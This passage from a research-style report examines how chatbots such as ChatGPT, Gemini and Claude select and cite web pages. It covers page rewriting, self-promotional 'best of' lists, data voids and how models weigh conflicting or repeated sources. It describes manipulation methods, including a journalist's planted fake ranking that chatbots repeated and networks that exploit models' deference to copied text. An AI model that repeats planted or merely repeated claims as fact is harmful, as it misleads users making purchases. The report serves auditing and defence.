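In the purifier example from the first section, a rewrite raised the chance that a page would be cited once the search had returned it from 0.4 to 0.5, but lowered the chance that the search would return it from 0.25 to 0.15. With a search in 80% of answers, the overall chance of a citation fell from 0.08 to 0.06. A test with fixed sources would show a 25% gain, even though the page lost a quarter of its citations. The rewrite would break even if the chance of retrieval fell only to 0.20, because 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.08.

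Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a complete system to test whether this happens. They filled an index with 171,003 web pages, retrieved pages with BM25, reranked them with a language model and had GPT-5 mini write answers from the top ten. For each of 2,700 queries, they chose one page that had reached the top ten, rewrote it, put it back into the index and ran the query again. They tried ten rewriting methods on the body text alone, on the title, description, headings and markup, and on both together. The table gives the averages.

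| Part of the page rewritten | In the top 20 at retrieval | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, description, headings and markup | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |

Rewriting the body text made pages harder to find and slightly less likely to be cited. One method expanded pages so much that their share in the top 20 fell from 58% to 37%, the largest drop of any method. Methods that replaced ordinary words also made pages harder to find. One rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", which few people search for.

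A test with fixed sources could have missed this. Of the pages with rewritten body text, 84% reached the model and 47% were cited, so the answers cited 56% of the pages that the model received. Before the rewriting, that share was 50%, so anyone who looked only at this last step would have seen an improvement. Part of that improvement is probably not real, because the pages that dropped out of the top ten had likely ranked near the bottom of it, and the model would have cited those less often anyway.

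Two features of the design may make the rewrites look worse than they are in practice. First, all the chosen pages started in the top ten, so reranking could push them out but could not bring in a page from outside. Second, the search used BM25, which scores pages by the words they share with the query. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a search by meaning, the average loss at retrieval shrank from 9% to 2%. ChatGPT's ordering of sources follows meaning more than shared words, so the smaller loss may be the better guide to its behaviour.

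Whether the gain from new titles, descriptions, headings and markup supports the consultants' advice depends on what those fields contained. One successful rewrite replaced the title "Panel Clarifies Advice" with one that named the panel and the topic, vitamin D. The system searched each field separately and combined the rankings, so a word in a heading counted in addition to the same word in the body. This design rewards informative headings, and outsiders don't know whether ChatGPT or Gemini does anything similar. The researchers didn't test markup on its own.

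### Comparing pages of the same website

Experiments can't easily cover the thousands of pages that commercial chatbots cite every day, so other researchers count citations on the live web. A simple count is misleading, however, because popular websites differ from obscure ones in many ways at once. An invented example with two websites shows the problem:

| | Pages with an FAQ block | Citations per page | Pages without | Citations per page |
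|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large retailer | 80 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Small testing site | 20 | 4 | 80 | 5 |
| Both together | 100 | 16 | 100 | 8 |

On each website, pages with an FAQ block receive one fewer citation than pages without. But when a consultant pools all 200 pages, those with an FAQ block appear to receive twice as many, because most of them are on the retailer's website, where pages receive many citations with or without an FAQ block. The pooled difference therefore reflects the retailer's popularity, not a benefit from the FAQ block. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

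Chen and Koudas found this pattern in citations they collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Among the quarter of websites with the most citations, 43% of pages had an FAQ block, compared with 23% among the quarter with the fewest. To remove the influence of the website, they put the citation counts of 12,038 pages on 1,120 websites on a logarithmic scale, so that a few very popular pages would not dominate, and subtracted each website's average from the counts of its pages. A page then counts as successful only if it exceeds the average for its own website.

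| Feature | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ block | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Markup in the common schema.org format | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

The differences across websites were all statistically significant, but none of the differences within websites were. Headings, lists and tables also made no clear difference within websites. Among the small software vendors in the second market that Chen and Koudas studied, an FAQ block was associated with 22.5% more citations across websites but 1.9% fewer within them.

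Among pages on the same website, those that matched the questions more closely were cited more. The researchers computed the similarity in meaning between every paragraph and all 651 questions and kept the highest value for each page. Pages whose best paragraph matched one standard deviation better received 15.5% more citations (95% interval 11.1% to 20.1%), and pages whose title matched one standard deviation better received 14.1% more. Both results held up in five statistical checks, which none of the features in the table passed.

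This comparison also has a weakness, because pages on the same website differ in subject. A page about prices may match many questions and be cited often because people often ask about prices. Rewriting a page about something else would not give it that advantage. Chen and Koudas provide better evidence by comparing, for a single page, a question for which a chatbot cited it with one for which it didn't. The page matched the first question better in 88% of cases. The page's subject is the same for both questions, so match clearly affects which questions a page is cited for. Match was much less useful for explaining how often a chatbot cited the page for any one question.

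Moore and Dunne (2026) reached similar conclusions in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, which analyzed about two million citations in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Both work for Discovered Labs, which measures how visible its clients are in AI answers. Their questions were about business software. Pages that shared one standard deviation more words with the questions received about 30% more citations. The effects of the usual recommendations mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers compared pages from the same website.

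Comparing pages pooled from different websites can give arbitrary results, as loading speed shows. Faster pages seemed to be cited more often in Chen and Koudas's data but less often in Moore and Dunne's, because the big, frequently cited brands there had slow websites. Both apparent effects vanished when pages were compared within the same website. The agreement between the two studies is less reassuring than it looks because they used almost the same statistical checks and could have missed the same problems.

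### Which kind of structure matters

Several studies report that structure helps. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored 18,151 cited pages by how much each seemed to shape the answer, using signs such as repeated citations and shared phrases. The top quarter of pages had 10.6 headings on average, compared with 0.85 in the bottom quarter.

But the top pages were also much longer, with 1,943 words against 170. That works out to about 5.4 headings per 1,000 words for the top quarter and 5.0 for the bottom quarter, which is almost the same. A long page has more facts and phrases that an answer can reuse, and it usually has headings. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't show whether headings cause anything. Pages in question-and-answer format scored 5.7% lower than other pages, while those with numbers scored 62% higher and those with definitions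 57% higher.

Chen and Koudas compared pages at the same place in ChatGPT's search results and found that pages with more headings had 1.28 times the odds of being cited. FAQ blocks (0.93) and schema.org markup (0.92) did not raise the odds. Moore and Dunne found about 5% more citations for independent pages with an FAQ section, whereas Chen and Koudas found 9% fewer. Moore and Dunne also mention an earlier analysis of 1,100 pages in which well-labelled page code was among the best predictors of citations, but that analysis did not compare pages from the same website. These effects are small or inconsistent, and a publisher has little reason to expect more citations from adding headings to an unchanged text.

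"Structure" can also mean the way a passage presents its information, and here the evidence is better. Three properties of a passage seem to help:

- It is direct. In the examples that Kim and colleagues examined, pages rose in the reranking when the answer to the query stood in an early paragraph, and fell when a rewrite moved the same answer further down.
- It is specific. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that all six models preferred a source that gave the price or the technical specifications to one that left them out.
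- It is self-contained. Retrieval systems often work with passages, so a sentence such as "It is also the quietest of the three" loses its meaning when the model doesn't receive the sentences before it.

The last of these has the least direct support. It follows from how retrieval works, but no experiment here tests it alone. Kim and colleagues tested it only in combination with other changes, which included putting the main claim first, moving key facts into the titles and headings, and replacing unclear pronouns with names. Together these changes raised the share of pages cited from 50% to 58%, more than any of the ten standard methods achieved.

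The testing site should therefore be cited more often if it writes "In our test, the purifier cleared smoke from a 12-square-metre bedroom in 14 minutes and costs $89" than if it writes "It performed very well for the money" under the heading "Our verdict". The first sentence is also more useful to readers, who can check the numbers. But a manufacturer can write an equally direct and specific sentence without testing anything, so the form of the passage doesn't show whether it is true.

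### Testing a single page

An auditor who suspects that layout or wording made a difference can start by giving the model the pages that the chatbot retrieved, in the order the search returned them, and changing one feature of one page. Because position has such a large effect, each version of the page has to appear in every position equally often. If the change makes no difference even then, that feature probably didn't decide the original answer. If it does, the auditor still has to find out whether the search would return the new version.

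Testing a rewrite on the live web can take many more runs than testing it with fixed sources. Suppose that rewriting the purifier page raises its chance of being cited from 40% to 50% once the model has the page, but lowers its overall citation rate on the live web from 8% to 6%. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 390 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the first effect, and about 2,550 for the same chance of detecting the second. This difference is one reason why so many researchers test only with fixed sources.

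A live test also needs a comparison group. A website can't normally show a chatbot the old and new versions of a page at the same time, and the sources of an answer change within weeks even if nobody edits anything. A publisher who adds an FAQ block in March and sees more citations in April therefore can't tell whether the block caused the increase. A better test is to change a random half of a few dozen similar pages on the same website and compare the two halves over the same weeks. Among the 45 studies in the survey, Martinez found none in which a technique had a stable, long-term effect on retrieval across several chatbots.

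## Why comparison pages and ranked lists shape recommendations

Someone who asks "Which budget air purifier is best for a bedroom?" wants help choosing between products, but many pages about purifiers don't compare them. A manufacturer's page describes one machine, and a forum thread may discuss only one fault. A comparison page judges several machines by the same criteria, and a ranked list also puts them in order. A chatbot that reads such a page gets a ready-made recommendation, and it may repeat the names, criteria and order along with the facts. Whoever writes the list can therefore strongly influence the answer, and the writer is often a company that sells one of the products.

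### Why a ranked list fits the question

The advantage starts with the search, where a list's title can closely match the query. For the purifier question, a chatbot might search for "best budget air purifier bedroom 2026", and a list called "The 7 Best Budget Air Purifiers for Bedrooms in 2026" repeats almost every word. Companies that sell promotion choose titles with this in mind. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a network of accounts that publish articles for paying clients in China, and examined 28,317 titles of ranked lists that the network's main accounts posted in 2026 on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. Of these titles, 63% contained a "top" number of products, 51% included the year and 50% repeated the query's keyword. Ranked lists grew from 16% of these accounts' placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese chatbots were adding web search. These figures show what sellers expect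 to work, but they don't measure whether it does.

A list also loses little information when the system splits pages into passages, because a short passage can hold several products with their prices and a verdict. To answer from separate product pages, the model has to find comparable figures for each product, decide which criteria matter and rank the products.

An invented test of three purifiers shows the difference. A reviewer might report it in three paragraphs, which a system could split into three passages:

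> The Alder took 14 minutes to clear the smoke from our test bedroom and the Birch only 9, but the Cedar needed 27.
>
> At night we measured the noise. The first machine was barely audible at 24 decibels, and the fastest one reached 31. The cheapest, at 38, kept one of us awake.
>
> Prices have moved since spring. The Alder now costs $89 and the Birch $129, while the Cedar has dropped to $75.

The same reviewer could publish a short comparison under the heading "Best budget air purifiers for a bedroom":

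| Rank | Purifier | Price | Clears smoke in | Noise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | $89 | 14 minutes | 24 dB | Quiet enough to sleep beside |
| 2 | Birch | $129 | 9 minutes | 31 dB | Fastest, but expensive |
| 3 | Cedar | $75 | 27 minutes | 38 dB | Cheapest, but loud |

Both versions contain the same nine measurements, but the table keeps each figure next to its product. If the search returns only the second paragraph of the prose, the model gets the 24-decibel figure without the name of the purifier.

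The table also adds an order, which the measurements alone don't determine. Sorting by noise puts the Alder first, by speed the Birch, and by price the Cedar. The Cedar's manufacturer could publish all nine figures accurately and still rank its own machine first as "best value", so verifying the figures in such a list isn't enough to justify its recommendation.

Researchers have measured only part of this mechanism. The previous section described evidence that chatbots cite pages for the questions those pages match best. Chen and Koudas also counted how many of their tracked internet providers each page named. Within a website, pages that named one standard deviation more providers received 11.8% more citations, mainly because chatbots cited them for a wider range of questions. The number of prices on a page had no such effect. The claim that a model adopts a list's order instead of comparing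 the options itself is an inference, because citation records don't show whether the model copied the order or reached the same one from the figures.

### Whether a comparison earns a page more citations

In the paired experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, one of the 18 tested features was whether a product review compared the product with alternatives. Both versions of the review had about the same length, so the comparison took the place of other text. All six models cited the version with the comparison first more often:

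| Model | Odds ratio for including a comparison | First citations out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.45 | 88 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.72 | 83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.55 | 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.14 | 68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.78 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.61 | 62 |

The right-hand column converts each odds ratio r into a share, r / (1 + r). The effect was statistically significant in at least four of the six models. For Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 mini, the statistical software warned that it could not estimate the uncertainty properly, so the highest figure in the table is among the least reliable. The odds ratios for the other three models range from 1.61 to 4.72. In every model, including the technical specifications helped more than including a comparison.

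Chen and Koudas found what looks like the opposite when they compared pages at the same position in ChatGPT's search results for questions about home internet. Comparison pages had 0.34 times the odds of being cited that other pages had, lists had 0.54 times, and the providers' own pages had 1.71 times. If another page in that position had a 20% chance of being cited, a comparison page would have about an 8% chance, a list 12% and a provider's page 30%.

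The models in the paired experiment chose between two nearly identical reviews, whereas ChatGPT in the other study chose among all the pages its search returned, which often included the provider's own. To support the sentence "the plan costs $50 a month", a model can cite the provider even if a comparison page lists the same price. Adding a comparison can therefore make a model prefer a review over a nearly identical one, while a page devoted to comparisons loses citations because models cite the original sources instead.

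Ranked lists can collect many citations overall, even when each has a low chance of being cited at a given place in the results, if the search returns enough of them. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, analysed more than 100,000 answers from five chatbots and found that ranked "best of" lists were the most-cited format, with about 21% of all citations. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells tracking of brands in AI answers. In Chen and Koudas's data, list pages also received more citations than articles on the same website, by 13% across all three chatbots (95% interval 2% to 25%), while comparison pages showed no clear difference.

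### How a list can supply names without a citation

Chen and Koudas describe a second way a page can matter. It is most visible in the market for proposal-writing software, where ChatGPT's model knew few of the vendors. In that market, when an answer cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer also named the vendor were 39.7 times higher in ChatGPT and 17.7 times higher in Gemini. For the large internet providers, the odds were 4.2 and 6.3 times higher, respectively.

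These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. If a vendor would otherwise appear in 2% of answers, an odds ratio of 39.7 corresponds to a chance of about 45%, and one of 4.2 to about 8%. The direction of causation is also uncertain. ChatGPT may name the vendor because it read the page, or it may choose the vendor first and then look for a page to cite. "Third-party page" also covers much more than ranked lists.

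ChatGPT's search behaviour makes the first explanation plausible. For the niche software, it added a brand of its own to only 3% of its queries, a far smaller share than for home internet. It learned vendors' names from a first round of results and often searched again for those vendors. Suppose the first search returns a list of five little-known programs. ChatGPT then searches for each program, and reads and cites the five vendors' websites. The user sees no link to the list, even though it determined which companies the answer considers.

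So an auditor has to distinguish between pages the chatbot consulted, pages it cited and pages that supplied its shortlist. A list can be all three, but it can also be consulted and supply the shortlist without being cited. Counting citations would then miss the list's influence, but an auditor can look for it in the retrieved pages described in the section on tracing.

A product can also drop out after it reaches the chatbot. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) followed 533 brands through about 37,000 runs with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and recorded whether each brand appeared in the retrieved material, in the answer or among the recommendations. All four authors work for Unusual, a company that advises brands on marketing to AI. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, category leaders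 such as Salesforce appeared in the search material for 77% of relevant questions, and small regional brands for 3%. Once a brand had appeared, the model recommended leaders 40% of the time and regional brands 13% of the time, a much smaller gap than in the search. About half of the specialist and regional brands never appeared in any run, so a single retrieved list that includes such a brand could give it a chance of being recommended that it would otherwise not have.

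### Whether third-party coverage is independent

Marketers call coverage that a company doesn't own, such as reviews and news, "earned media." Chen and Koudas cite an earlier study they wrote with two colleagues, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), which found that AI search strongly favored earned media over brands' own pages. Their newer data show that this varies by product and market. For home internet, 83% of Gemini's citations went to third-party websites, but 64% of ChatGPT's went to the providers' own. For software, about half of each chatbot's citations went to vendors' websites.

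Third-party coverage isn't always impartial, because competitors are third parties too. In Kumar's data, about 78% of citations went to corporate websites, a category that includes both the brand's own pages and its competitors' pages. If the maker of the Cedar publishes a purifier ranking, a tool that tracks the Alder may count that ranking as outside coverage, even though it is a sales page for the Cedar.

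Minuttia × Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* (October 2026) is the largest recent count of such pages. Minuttia is a content marketing agency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers asked 18,084 questions about software on Google Search, AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, and labelled the pages the results pointed to. Nearly all the questions were requests for alternatives to a product or comparisons between products.

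Between 34% and 47% of the cited lists were self-promotional, meaning a vendor had published a list featuring its own product. Of these, 87% ranked the vendor first and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. The share of self-promotional lists ranged from 12% to 76% across software categories, so an average for all software is a poor guide to a particular purchase. The 20 most-cited vendors received only 6% of citations, so excluding a handful of websites would not solve the problem.

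Other counts are much lower. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* examined 232,000 citations of 13,000 lists about software between December 2025 and February 2026, and attributed about 11% to companies that ranked their own products. The figure for ChatGPT was about 4%. Questions about alternatives to a named product may turn up more sellers' lists than general questions do, and the two studies may also define "self-promotional" differently.

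Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, reported that the marketing software company Ahrefs reviewed more than 26,000 pages that ChatGPT had cited, and almost 44% were "best" lists of every kind, including those by independent reviewers. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, seems to have misread this research in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, where he said that when people ask for the best of something, ChatGPT cites a company's own list in about 44% of cases.

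The trend is also disputed. Peec AI found no decline in self-promotional lists over its 12 weeks, whereas Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reported a 30% fall from one month to the next in early 2026. Both companies work in marketing and chose their own questions. Sources also change within weeks, so neither result is a reliable guide to current answers.

### When the seller's list recommends its competitors

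Publishing a list doesn't guarantee the publisher a recommendation. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, search consultant Lily Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 "best [category] software" questions on three dates between April and June 2026. The overviews cited vendors' own lists 323 times, and in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the vendor. When asked for the best help desk software, for example, the AI Overview cited lists by Pylon and Crisp but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout, which both lists included.

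Ray concludes that Google changed how it treats these lists, so that a small company's list now counts in favor of its competitors. The data can't establish either point. They begin in April, so they don't cover any period before the supposed change. Zendesk is also so well known that Google might have recommended it without the lists. Testing whether Pylon's list helped Zendesk would require removing the list from the model's input and asking again. Ray does show that Google can cite a company's list without recommending that company. An auditor who counts only the answers that recommended the list's publisher would miss more than two thirds of the answers that cited a seller's list.

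### An invented ranking of hot-dog eaters

In February 2026, Germain tested how easy it is to plant a ranking and described the result in a BBC article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes*. He published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put himself first. The page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which doesn't exist. He filled the other places with real reporters who had given permission and people he had made up.

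Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that within 24 hours, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Claude may have treated the page as unreliable, or its search may not have found the page yet.

Germain's test was small and informal, with no record of how many times he asked each question. It is still strong evidence that his page caused the chatbots' answers, because he invented the contest and the chatbots had no other source for it. Studies of real products can rarely rule out other sources.

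When Gizmodo asked the question after Germain's article appeared, the AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of famous technology reporters. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain, linked to his page and attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source.

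The companies may have intervened, or the chatbots may have found the new articles that exposed the joke. Either way, the correction didn't extend to another of Germain's pages, a ranking of invented traffic police officers who twirl hula hoops. During his interview with Scientific American, after the BBC article was published, the presenter searched for the best hula-hooping traffic officers, and the AI Overview described two of the invented officers as if they were real.

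In May, Google updated its spam policies to state that they cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search. Google told reporters that the change only clarified rules it already enforced, according to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026).

### Data voids

Germain's question was a data void, meaning that few or no reliable pages addressed it, so a single new page could dominate the results. Google's statistics showed that practically nobody searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, and nobody but Germain had a reason to write about them. His page had no better source to outrank, and the model had no prior knowledge that contradicted it.

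A question about bedroom purifiers is different because a new page has to compete with hundreds of existing ones to appear in the search results, and then with the other retrieved pages to be used in the answer. The model's training also affects which brands it recommends. Chen and Koudas asked models to rank brands without any evidence and tested how consistent the rankings were. For the large internet providers, one fixed score per brand correctly predicted the order of 75% of pairs in ChatGPT's model and 92% in Gemini's. For the niche software vendors, it predicted only 64% and 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting the models search raised this to about 80%. The pages a model finds matter more when its rankings without them are less consistent.

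Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival hot-dog article in which she ranked herself first, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his BBC article, which called it false. One failed attempt can't establish the cause, but it shows that publishing such an article doesn't always change a chatbot's answer.

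A topic can have many pages and still be a data void, because the term refers to a lack of reliable pages. Thousands of websites discuss hair transplants, yet Gizmodo reports that chatbot answers about the "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey" drew on press releases for the highly ranked clinics. A narrow question can also lack reliable pages even when the wider subject is well covered. Good tests of air purifiers are easy to find, but perhaps nobody independent has tested which purifier under $80 works best in a damp bedroom with two cats. A seller can still publish a page with that question as its title.

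Such questions may be common. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that about 15% of Google searches in 2025 had never been made before. Many of these must be new wordings of familiar questions, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many searches reach a data void. A later section describes controlled publication experiments on how much a new page can change answers to better-covered questions.

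### Signs of an answer built on a seller's own list

A reader can often recognise such an answer without seeing the search records. The signs below are based on the patterns in sellers' lists. Each is a reason to check the answer more closely rather than dismiss it, because a company that ranks itself first may also make the best product.

- **A cited ranking comes from a company that appears in it.** Compare the web address with the product names. Don't wait for a disclosure, because most sellers' lists have no clear one.
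- **The answer follows one source closely.** The same products appear in the same order, sometimes with the same labels, such as "best for small teams". An answer that combined several tests would be unlikely to match any one of them so exactly.
- **An unfamiliar name comes first, followed by the market leaders.** Look for an independent page that also recommends the unfamiliar product. If only its maker does, the first place has no outside support.
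- **The winner gets more detail than the rest.** A seller can describe every feature of its own product but may give each competitor one sentence and a drawback.
- **The criteria suit the winner, and nobody measured them.** "Best overall value" needs a price and a test result for every product. Try sorting the same products by the criterion that matters to you and see whether the order changes.
- **The answer cites a seller's list but doesn't recommend the seller.** The list may still have supplied the names of the competitors, so check whether products that it left out deserve a place.

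Even if the source list doesn't include a seller's ranking, the chatbot may have taken its shortlist from one it read but didn't cite. The user can ask again for products that independent laboratories have tested, with a link to each test, and see which products from the first shortlist remain.

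## Checking how the model weighs conflicting sources

Suppose a chatbot retrieves two pages about the Alder, the invented air purifier from the previous section. A consumer agency gives its noise as 24 decibels, and a forum user gives 33. The chatbot may repeat only one of these figures, without telling the reader that the sources disagree. Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers a page that contradicts the model's prior knowledge. An auditor who knows which pages the model read can test why it chose one claim over the other. The choice may have depended on the publisher's name, the order of the pages, the number of times the claim appeared or the brand it concerned.

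### A test with two pages that disagree

The auditor gives the model both pages directly, asks a question that they answer differently, and changes one thing at a time:

1. Choose claims that can't both be true. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, give the example of one page that places coral snakes in Africa and another that places them in the southern United States. Both are right, because they describe different groups of snakes.
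2. Make the claims equally plausible. An invented product or person works best, because the model's prior knowledge can't settle the question.
3. Change only the publisher, the order, the number of repetitions or the brand name, and keep every other word the same.
4. Run each version with the pages in both orders.
5. Measure how far the model's choice shifts.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, express the shift as a preference score:

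preference score = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

P(A) is the model's probability for answer A as a share of its total for A and B. If the model gives 0.56 to A, 0.24 to B and the rest to other words, P(A) is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. With invented numbers for the Alder, where A is the agency's 24 decibels:

| Order of the pages | P(A), no sources named | P(A), sources named | Difference |
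|---|---|---|---|
| 24-decibel page first | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 33-decibel page first | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The preference score is 0.18, or 18 percentage points in favour of the agency. The second column also shows a position effect, a change caused only by a source's place in the model's input. Without names, the model chose 24 decibels 30 percentage points more often when the page giving that figure came first. An auditor who tested only the named version with the agency first would have seen 0.85 and could have attributed it all to the agency's reputation.

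When a chatbot's probabilities aren't available, an auditor can ask the same question repeatedly and use the share of responses that give a particular answer. Detecting a rise from 55% to 73% takes about 110 answers with the names and 110 without, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success.

### Relevance and the look of credibility

Wan and colleagues ran an early version of this test on real web text. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for paragraphs on both sides. One version of the collection had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. Each model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and answered the question. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

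In four of the five models, all except GPT-4, paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often. The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either made no difference to the win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate considerably, although the sentence contained no evidence.

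This experiment tested how language models respond to how credible a text looks. It provides little evidence about whether they consider who published it, because the models saw no web addresses, publication dates or page headings, and so had little chance to tell a medical journal from a supplement shop. The researchers also told them to use only the text provided. People often cite the result as proof that language models ignore credibility, but the test was too narrow to show that.

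### What a publisher's name adds

Schuster and colleagues directly tested how a source's publisher affects a model's response to conflicting claims. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims about invented subjects, such as people, buildings and products, and put the facts in plain tables so that writing style couldn't affect the results. They also invented the sources, which included newspapers, government agencies, social media users and private individuals.

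All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Eleven preferred governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Across all the models, governments ranked first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title mattered little.

Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when given that option, even though nothing in the two tables showed which was right. When the sources weren't named, Qwen2.5 7B gave this option an average probability of 2%, while the larger Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. A user of a model like Qwen2.5 7B would usually get a definite answer to a question that the evidence left open.

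Real publishers have reputations that the model may have learned in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models pairs of articles with the same content under different publishers' names, and asked which article was better. The larger models had strong, similar preferences, while the smallest had weak ones.

These preferences depended on the subject. Models chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% when it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is sensible because few publishers or shops are equally good at everything.

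Khan and colleagues found a less reassuring result with real news. For each of 3,855 events, the models chose among three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles alone, the choices shifted towards the articles that now carried the favoured names. Telling the models not to be biased towards any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its X handle. Models might therefore prefer an impostor with a convincing name to a real outlet with an unfamiliar one.

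Both experiments have a limit. Khan and colleagues asked about quality, such as which article had higher journalistic standards, and a model could pick the famous outlet without believing its version of a disputed fact. Schuster and colleagues asked about facts, but their sources were invented and had no track record.

### How repetition can outweigh a better source

A preference for official sources helps only if it holds when a competing claim appears on many pages, as often happens on the web. Schuster and colleagues therefore set one government source against a social media claim presented in three ways. The table gives the average change in the preference score compared with one source on each side.

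| Social media side | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 |

In the first and third arrangements, all the models switched to the social media claim. In the second, they kept to the government's claim, though as many people contradicted it as in the first. The models' apparent deference to a majority is therefore mostly a response to repeated text. A second user added about 6 points when the text appeared once, while a second copy of the text added 30 without any new source. A network of websites that repeat one claim could exploit this.

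The researchers told the models to assess the sources' credibility and to disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to ignore copies. The method uses two versions of the model. A frozen "teacher" reads a conflict without repetition, and a "student" reads the same conflict both without repetition and with one table repeated. Training adjusts the student to give the teacher's probabilities in both cases, by minimising

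0.2 × KL(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × KL(teacher, student with repetition)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. If the teacher gives the two answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and repetition has pushed the student to 0.40 and 0.60, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.6) = 0.18. The first term of the training loss preserves the student's ordinary preferences, and the second, which has four times the weight, removes the influence of the copy.

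The training examples named only newspapers and individuals, while the test used governments and social media. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the shift caused by repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when the two kinds of source disagreed. The model's preference for governments over social media rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The original preference was small, which helps explain why a single copy could reverse the ranking. The researchers trained only this model, on short tables with exact copies, and they don't know whether the method works on ordinary web pages.

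Stronger models may handle copies better. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models by giving them news reports with false claims about invented people and asking whether each claim was true. The table shows how many of the 80 false claims the models accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
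| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise in acceptance from 64% to 76% could be chance, but it accepted the claim every time when given three differently worded reports. Since a language model can reword a report in seconds, Gemini's resistance to copies protects only against copying without rewording. Adding the names Reuters, AP and BBC News to the reports didn't raise acceptance in any of the models.

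Gemini 2.5 Pro also overreacted to the note. Three reprints of a story provide as much evidence as the original, so Gemini should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report. It accepted none, and it rejected true statements about invented people too. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting the sources.

### How much the order matters

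Studies of position effects seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things. In the paired reviews by Vishwakarma and colleagues, for example, the first text had a huge advantage, but only in which source a model cited first. A model that cited both texts in the order it read them would show the same effect.

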